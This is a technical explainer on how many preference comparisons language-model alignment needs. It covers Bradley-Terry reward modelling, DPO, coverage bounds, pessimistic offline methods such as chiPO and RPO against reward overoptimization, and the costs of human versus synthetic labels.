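# How many preference comparisons language model alignment needs: sample-complexity theory, the algorithms built on it and their tests

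## Learning from comparisons, and how the comparisons are counted

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Each judgement is called a comparison, or label, and may come from a paid annotator, a user or another model. Preference training comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Theorists study an algorithm's sample complexity, which is the number of comparisons it needs before the resulting model is provably close to the best one available.

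Preference training no longer dominates the later stages of training. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists it as one of three methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2025, the best-known recipes have centred on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Comparisons are still used where answers can't be checked. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives examples such as which of two poems is better, or which tone is kinder.

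### From comparisons to a policy

In the theory, a language model is a policy $\pi$ that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning to produce a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers then draw two responses to each prompt from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and an annotator prefers one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$.

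To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

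If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95%. Real preferences may not reduce to a single number per response, and some papers assume only a general preference model, which allows any table of probabilities that one response is preferred to another.

The next step is to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, normally a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single score. Developers choose its parameters $\phi$ by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable, which means minimizing

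$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. Finally they train the policy to earn high reward without moving too far from where it began. The KL-regularized objective expresses both aims:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a fitted reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The pipeline optimizes this objective by reinforcement learning, commonly with the PPO algorithm.

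### The optimal policy, and how DPO follows from it

The objective has an exact solution, and much of the theory rests on it. Define, for a given prompt,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Rearranging the definition to isolate $r$ and putting the result into the objective leaves

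$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi_r$. When $r$ is the true reward, theorists write this optimum as $\pi^\star_\beta$.

Unfortunately nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round the difficulty by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

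$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written in terms of policies alone:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

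The last move is to put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum stands, and to fit it by maximum likelihood just as one would have fitted the reward model. The result is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the value of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

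which is the loss for fitting a reward model with $h_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. No separate reward model appears, and no reinforcement learning, because $h_\theta$ plays the part of the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that is larger the more wrongly this implicit reward orders the pair. At the start, when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, every comparison has the same weight of one half.

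Because of this cancellation, comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward on a prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to that prompt changes none of the choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal policy either, so not knowing the absolute level does no harm.

### A worked example

If a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good one probability 0.01, then the closed form gives the good response probability $0.01\,e^{1/\beta} / (0.01\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.99)$.

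| $\beta$ | Optimal probability of the good response | Ratio to its reference probability | Shortfall of the reference policy in $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | about 100 | 0.53 |

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is so heavy that the optimal policy still gives the bad answer 97% of the time. The reference policy is already within 0.01 of the optimum, so a developer satisfied with that accuracy needs no comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy almost always gives the good answer, and the reference policy is far from optimal. The hard and interesting cases for counting comparisons are therefore those with small $\beta$, where the optimal policy can favor answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

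At $\beta = 0.1$, identifying the better response with 95% confidence takes roughly 550 labels on pairs drawn from the reference policy, but only 11 if the two responses can be paired deliberately. A pair from the reference policy includes the good response with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. The other 98% of labels compare two copies of the same bad answer and provide no information. It therefore takes about 50 pairs on average to get one with a good response, and there is a 37% chance that 50 pairs contain none. When a pair contains both responses, the annotator picks the good one only 73% of the time, so it takes 11 such pairs for a simple majority to favor the good response with 95% confidence.

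### Stating the question precisely

The example has one prompt and two responses. To say anything general, theorists fix a target accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of comparisons that guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfying

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

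For algorithms that learn while they collect labels, papers often bound the regret instead. This is the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, where $\pi^{(t)}$ is the policy in use at round $t$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi^{(t)}) \Big).$$

A regret bound converts easily into a sample-complexity bound. The best of the $T$ policies is at least as good as their average, so its shortfall is at most $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and one can solve for the $T$ that brings it down to $\varepsilon$. The learner must still identify the best policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) suggest using validation data for this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, but the stated sample complexity does not count that data.

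One assumption behind guarantees of this kind is realizability, which means that the class of models being fitted contains the correct one. For a class of policies $\Pi$, this means $\pi^\star_\beta \in \Pi$; for a class of reward models, it means the class contains the true reward. The closed form connects the two versions, since each reward determines an optimal policy and each policy determines a reward up to a constant. If realizability fails, some of the shortfall may remain however many labels are collected.

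Coverage concerns the data. It measures how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses that matter, usually by the largest ratio between the policy one wants and the policy one samples from. With the reference policy as the collector,

$$C(\pi^\star_\beta) = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A large value means poor coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a good one by chance. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 100 responses, or the same 50 pairs as before. Some theorems need a stronger version that also takes the supremum over every policy in $\Pi$, so the data must cover bad candidates as well as the optimum.

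Coverability asks what the coverage would be if one could choose the best possible distribution $\mu$ to collect from:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\, \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\, \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

For the two-response prompt, let $\mu$ pick each response half the time. No policy gives either response a probability above 1, so the ratio never exceeds 2. The problem has a coverability of at most 2 and, under its reference policy, a coverage coefficient near 100, and the distance between those figures is roughly what a well-designed exploration method could hope to save. (Readers who go to the papers should take care here. Xie and colleagues write $C_{\text{cov}}$ for coverability, and Foster and colleagues use the same symbol for coverage.)

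### Reading a bound

Most of the theorems arrive at something of this shape:

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{C \cdot \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a coverage or coverability coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Xie and colleagues prove a bound of this form with coverability as $C$. The $\varepsilon^2$ comes from ordinary statistics. The error of an estimate from $n$ noisy observations shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the comparisons. The logarithm reflects how quickly data eliminates wrong candidates: the chance that any one of them keeps fitting by luck falls exponentially with the number of labels, and squaring the number of candidates therefore only doubles the bill. Coverage enters in direct proportion.

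For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, $C = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 1,400 comparisons. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 raises this to about 5,500. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, it is about 69,000.

Such a bound shows how the number of comparisons grows, not how many to collect in practice. A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ policies, whose logarithm is about 89 billion. Even with $C = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives nearly 18 trillion comparisons, whereas real datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands. Networks evidently need far fewer than the worst case. The formula also omits constants, slowly growing factors and, in most results that assume the Bradley-Terry model, a factor exponential in the reward range $R_{\max}$, the largest possible difference in reward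 between two responses. Growth rates are still useful for comparing algorithms. If one algorithm's bound contains the coverage coefficient of the reference policy and another's contains only coverability, the second is guaranteed to need far fewer labels on some problems, which can be described in advance.

### Three costs that papers mix

"Efficient" may refer to human labels, to generated responses or to computation, and an algorithm can save one by spending another.

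The number of responses far exceeds the number of labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). For each prompt in a batch of 64, their online algorithm generates sixteen responses and sends only two of them to a simulated annotator. It then generates sixteen responses for each of another 64 prompts and scores them with its own reward model, without asking for labels. That makes 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or 32 to one, so the method would look inefficient if judged by the number of responses.

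Foster and colleagues count queries for feedback, $T_{\text{data}}$, separately from calls to a sampling oracle, $T_{\text{comp}}$, where each call draws one response from a model. (They treat feedback as a numerical reward, but their main algorithms extend to comparisons.) For a simple family of policies, they prove that poor coverage need not increase $T_{\text{data}}$, but that for every algorithm $T_{\text{comp}}$ is at least of the order of $C(\pi^\star_\beta)$ or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, whichever is smaller. Clever exploration can therefore avoid the extra feedback queries, but not the computation needed to find a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

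Foster and colleagues count labels because feedback is often slow or expensive to gather, so it usually runs out before computation does. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 in annotators' pay alone, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for some 39,000 to 45,000 samples. A synthetic comparison for training helpfulness cost them about one cent, which covered a conversation written by a small model, both candidate responses and 32 votes from a judge model on which was better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that used people and models together to curate comparisons, gives a broadly consistent estimate that labels from language models cost one to two orders of magnitude less than full human annotation.

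If a model can label a pair for a cent, only human labels are scarce, and a reduction in labels measured with a simulated annotator saves money only for someone who would otherwise have paid people. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic helpfulness data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. But the synthetic gains flattened out well below $1,000, which they attributed to the quality of the data, all of which came from one small generator and one judge. Human data kept improving, and at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the best synthetic result on two of the three base models. On summarization, human data never caught up. A language model also scored all of these tests, which may favor data labelled by another language model. Economizing on human comparisons still seems worthwhile, but in fewer cases than the theory papers tend to assume, namely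 those where people can supply information that the available judge models cannot.

Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown.

### When the comparisons are collected

How much a model learns from a given number of labels can depend on which model wrote the responses. Asghari and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In offline training on a fixed dataset, the initial policy writes all the responses, and developers fit a reward model to the labels once and then optimize the policy. In periodic training, developers train a new policy on all the data gathered so far after each large block of labels (400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, in their study), and that policy writes the next block of responses. In fully online training, developers update the policy after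 every small batch (64 comparisons in their study), and the updated policy writes the next responses.

The two-response prompt shows why this matters. A fixed dataset of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy contains about 20 informative pairs, meaning pairs that compare the good response with the bad one. Suppose those 20 are enough to raise the good response's probability to one half. If the next 1,000 pairs come from the improved policy, about 500 of them are informative. Sampling from the model currently in training, known as on-policy sampling, therefore improves coverage as the model improves. It doesn't help if the first 1,000 pairs happen to contain no good response.

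The well-known early example is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on responses from an initial 52-billion-parameter model. They collected another 52,000 on filtered responses, typically generating sixteen candidates and keeping those that an early reward model scored highest. Then, for about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers newly trained models roughly once a week and collected 22,000 more comparisons. They called this "iterated online" training, but noted that they trained a new model at each iteration instead of continuing with the old one, so it was periodic by the definitions above.

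Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one model on the 44,000 original comparisons and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters when the number of labels is fixed. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating in particular, because a third of the mixture came from the filtered responses and because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, their crowdworkers probably got better at the job during the project. The comparisons also got harder. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on the filtered data and 67% on the weekly data,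 where both responses tended to be good.

Human labelling still follows much the same schedule. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks, with the buyer hoping for visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week. Shorter periods help, as Asghari and colleagues note, but retraining the models from scratch each period soon requires a burdensome amount of computation. Their online algorithm avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch, but it needs an annotator who can respond before the next batch. A simulated annotator can respond immediately, unlike a vendor's workforce. The theory usually assumes the extreme case, in which the policy is updated after every comparison. Xie and colleagues state that, at least for their own algorithm, the guarantee still holds with fewer rounds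 and a larger batch of labels in each.

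## Training on a fixed dataset: pessimism turned into a loss term

In offline training, annotators never see the responses the trained policy writes. Training pushes the policy toward responses with a high fitted reward, but some of these score high only because the reward model had almost no data on them and overestimated their quality. As training continues, the fitted reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

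Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether any algorithm could avoid it. The dataset might lack the necessary information, or existing algorithms might use it poorly. Better algorithms do help, at least under the Bradley-Terry model. They rely on pessimism, which means acting on the least favorable reward estimate that fits the data, so the policy avoids responses the data barely cover.

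### Why an accurate reward model can give a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed a simple version of the usual pipeline. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^{\star\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of the prompt and response. For a language model, one can think of $\phi$ as the network with its last layer removed, so that training adjusts only a final scoring layer. Let $\Delta^\star_i$ be the true reward difference in the $i$-th compared pair and $\hat\Delta_i$ the difference fitted by maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

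$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\Delta_i - \Delta^\star_i\big)^2} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows. The fitted reward therefore becomes accurate on the data.

But the left-hand side of the bound is an average over the pairs in the dataset. If a response appears in one pair out of a thousand, its fitted reward difference can be wrong by 30 times the average error without violating the bound. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward will choose that response if the error raises its fitted reward above the others. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which this greedy policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, for every $n$ above 1. They also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size, and found that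 the greedy policy stayed poor even though the fitted reward converged.

Their repair, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps every $\theta$ that is close enough to the fitted $\hat\theta$ to be plausible. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any plausible $\theta$ gives it, and returns the policy with the highest score. In the linear case the score has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f_n\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

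Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $f_n$ is the right-hand side of the previous bound, and $\Sigma$ averages the outer products of the feature differences in the compared pairs. The norm is large when the policy's responses have features that the comparisons rarely tested. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the formula measures everything relative to a fixed vector $v$, such as the features of the most common response. (The version here assumes that $\Sigma$ is invertible. Otherwise a small multiple of the identity matrix goes into it.)

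The resulting policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^\star} - v)\big\|,$$

where $J$ is plain expected reward with no KL penalty. The last factor is the coverage term, and it involves only the best policy $\pi^\star$. The argument is short. The chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the score of $\pi^\star$, because the algorithm picks the maximum. And the score of $\pi^\star$ is below its true value by at most twice its own uncertainty. Errors about all the other policies never enter. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, no algorithm can do better across all problems with the same bound on the coverage term.

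### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has a good response A with true reward 1 and two bad responses, B and C, with reward 0. The reference policy gives A probability 0.9, B 0.098 and C 0.002. Among 1,100 pairs sampled from this policy, about 194 compare A with B and about four compare A with C. Probably none compare B with C, and the remaining 900 or so contain the same response twice.

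Suppose A beats B in 142 of the 194 comparisons, which is the expected number, and C beats A in three out of four by luck. Measured relative to A, the fitted reward is $\log(52/142) = -1.0$ for B and $\log 3 = 1.1$ for C, so the greedy policy always gives C and earns nothing. But the standard error is 0.16 for B and 1.15 for C. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate gives $-1.3$ for B and $-1.2$ for C, while A is 0 by definition, so the pessimistic policy always gives A.

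C had only a 6% chance of doing so well. But a language model can produce an enormous number of rare responses, and maximizing the fitted reward moves the policy toward whichever of them did well by chance.

Pessimism is a drawback if C is really the best response, with reward 2, because the policy keeps giving A until C's lower estimate rises above zero. C would beat A 73% of the time, and at that rate it takes about 21 comparisons between them to raise the estimate that far. Only 0.36% of pairs from the reference policy compare A with C, so getting 21 such comparisons takes about 5,800 pairs.

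### Why a KL penalty does not do the same job

Nobody can compute the set of plausible reward models exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggested that a penalty for deviating from the reference policy could replace it, and took their theory as support for the penalties already in use. Huang and colleagues disagree, arguing that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

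The example shows the problem. A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.002) = 6.2$ from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ it pays a penalty of 0.62 and gains 1.1 in fitted reward, so the move looks worthwhile. The uncertainty about C grows much faster than the logarithm. Huang and colleagues show that if the fitted reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2$ on pairs from the reference policy, its error on the responses of another policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

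$$\sqrt{C_1(\pi)\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2}, \qquad C_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C_1$ is a coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest one. Up to a constant shift and scaling, it equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so a chi-squared penalty grows with $C_1$, which governs the uncertainty. For the policy that always gives C, $C_1$ is 500 and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 50.

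### Chi-squared preference optimization

One could fit a reward model and optimize it under this penalty by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues instead build the penalty into DPO. Write $z_\theta(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO uses the implicit reward $\beta\log z_\theta$. Their algorithm, χPO, uses

$$h^{\chi}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(z_\theta(x,y) + \log z_\theta(x,y)\big),$$

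$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[h^\chi_\theta(x,y_w) - h^\chi_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

where the clipping keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$. The new term $z_\theta$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula that turns a policy into a reward then breaks down. The logarithm can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

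This change limits how far the optimal policy can move. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a KL penalty lets it multiply a response's reference probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. The mixed penalty allows only about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. For a reward range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, those factors are roughly 22,000 and 11. Applied to the fitted rewards of the three-response example, the rules give these policies:

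| Policy | A | B | C | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.01 |
| Mixed chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.98 |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The KL penalty would also work here with a larger $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy gives A 97% of the time. But Huang and colleagues show that a suitable $\beta$ doesn't always exist. They start from a prompt with a safe response of reward one half, which the reference policy gives half the time, and two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$ each. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. A fourth response, also with reward 0, takes the remaining probability. With $n$ comparisons, the data have a fair chance of containing neither rare response,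 and the fit may then assign the high reward to the wrong one. The KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds of that response against the safe one by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. Once $\beta$ falls to $1/(2\log n)$, this factor reaches $n$ and cancels out the response's rarity. Raising $\beta$ protects against the mistake, but in a more elaborate version of the problem it also leaves the policy too close to the reference. Even with the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO's error there shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's.

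The rare responses in this construction get rarer as $n$ grows. If the reference policy were held fixed instead, enough comparisons would eventually reveal the error, so the result is about how many labels that takes.

The guarantee for χPO, again in plain reward, is

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi^\star)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

so the number of comparisons grows like $C_1(\pi^\star)\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\pi^\star$ can be any policy one wants to compete with, and only that policy needs good coverage. The guarantee for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. χPO earns its bound under two assumptions: the policy class contains the optimum under the mixed penalty, and the implicit reward difference between any two responses never exceeds $V_{\max}$. Developers can enforce the bound on implicit rewards by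 clipping. The proof also needs a well-chosen $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too large the policy stays too close to the reference, and if it is too small the policy exploits errors in the fitted reward. The best value depends on $C_1(\pi^\star)$, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge the bound still holds with $C_1$ squared.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the TL;DR comparison dataset. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline, and the win rates below are averages over three training runs.

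| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO hardly improved on a well-tuned DPO, and the two were indistinguishable at DPO's usual settings of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data. χPO degraded much less than DPO when training ran longer or the penalty was weaker, which is where the theory predicts overoptimization. The 2024 experiment used a very small model and kept the dataset fixed, so it supports the explanation of overoptimization but doesn't measure how many labels χPO saves.

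All of this depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Under a general preference model there may be no single best response, so Huang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, with a largest ratio of at most 2. Yet any algorithm, given any number of comparisons, has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, because identifying such a policy also requires data on its possible opponents. In this setting, overoptimization can come from missing information that no algorithm can make up for.

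### A fine-tuning loss derived from an adversary

Practitioners had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones. The same thing happens in the four-response problem, where DPO moves probability from everything in the dataset to a response outside it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler case, in which the dataset's only comparison prefers response $a$ to response $b$, and a third response $c$ is the worst of all. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$, so it reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b) = 0$. A policy that gives $a$ and $c$ half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $a$.

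Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because for any one comparison it changes the size of DPO's gradient and not its direction. Liu and colleagues obtain a different direction from a pessimistic objective. They choose the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_b) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

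Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_b$ from a baseline policy. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to the comparisons, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adversary. The adversary can lower the reward of the policy's responses, but $\mathcal{L}(r)$ penalizes any disagreement with the data. It can therefore lower the reward more on rare responses, where doing so adds almost nothing to the loss, than on well-covered ones.

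Now suppose that the maximum and the minimum can trade places. The inner problem is then to find the best policy for a given reward, which has the familiar closed-form solution $\pi_r$ with value $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains of the adversarial term is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[-r(x,y_b) + \beta\log Z(x)]$. By the same identity that gives DPO, this equals $-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}\log(\pi_r(y_b\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x))$. Dropping the part that doesn't depend on $\pi_r$ and substituting the policy in training gives

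$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses from the dataset as the baseline, so the algorithm, regularized preference optimization (RPO), is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on those responses. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the extra term makes "always give $a$" the only solution. Other researchers had already combined preference losses with fine-tuning terms, but without this justification.

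For the adversarial objective, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in plain reward falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ against any policy that the data cover, if the class of reward models contains the true reward and all rewards lie in a bounded range. The guarantee carries over to the practical loss only if the maximum and minimum can be swapped, which requires a form of convexity. Roughly, for any two reward models in the class, the class must contain a third that does at least as well for the adversary as a weighted average of the two, whatever the policy. Linear reward models satisfy this condition. Huang and colleagues argue that language models don't, and prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail even when the data cover a good policy. The derivation is a good reason to try the fine-tuning term, but it doesn't guarantee that the term works for neural networks.

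Liu and colleagues tested RPO by retraining two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used UltraFeedback, a comparison dataset with about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons.

| Test | Mistral: RPO | Mistral: DPO | Gemma: RPO | Gemma: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
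| Head-to-head win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses notably higher during training, as intended. It improved quality consistently, but only by a small amount. The head-to-head tests used 150 examples per model, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. Like the χPO results, these are from 2024 and cover only small models, and the test did not vary the number of comparisons.

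### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

In all the bounds so far, the number of comparisons grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is unavoidable in the worst case when the shortfall is measured in plain reward. Since 2025, several papers have obtained bounds that grow more slowly by measuring the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective $J_\beta$ instead.

This follows from the identity that a policy's shortfall in $J_\beta$ is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum. An error of size $e$ in the fitted reward changes the log-probabilities by about $e/\beta$. The KL divergence between two nearby policies grows with the square of that change, so the shortfall is about $\beta(e/\beta)^2 = e^2/\beta$. Since $e^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the shortfall does too, and reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples.

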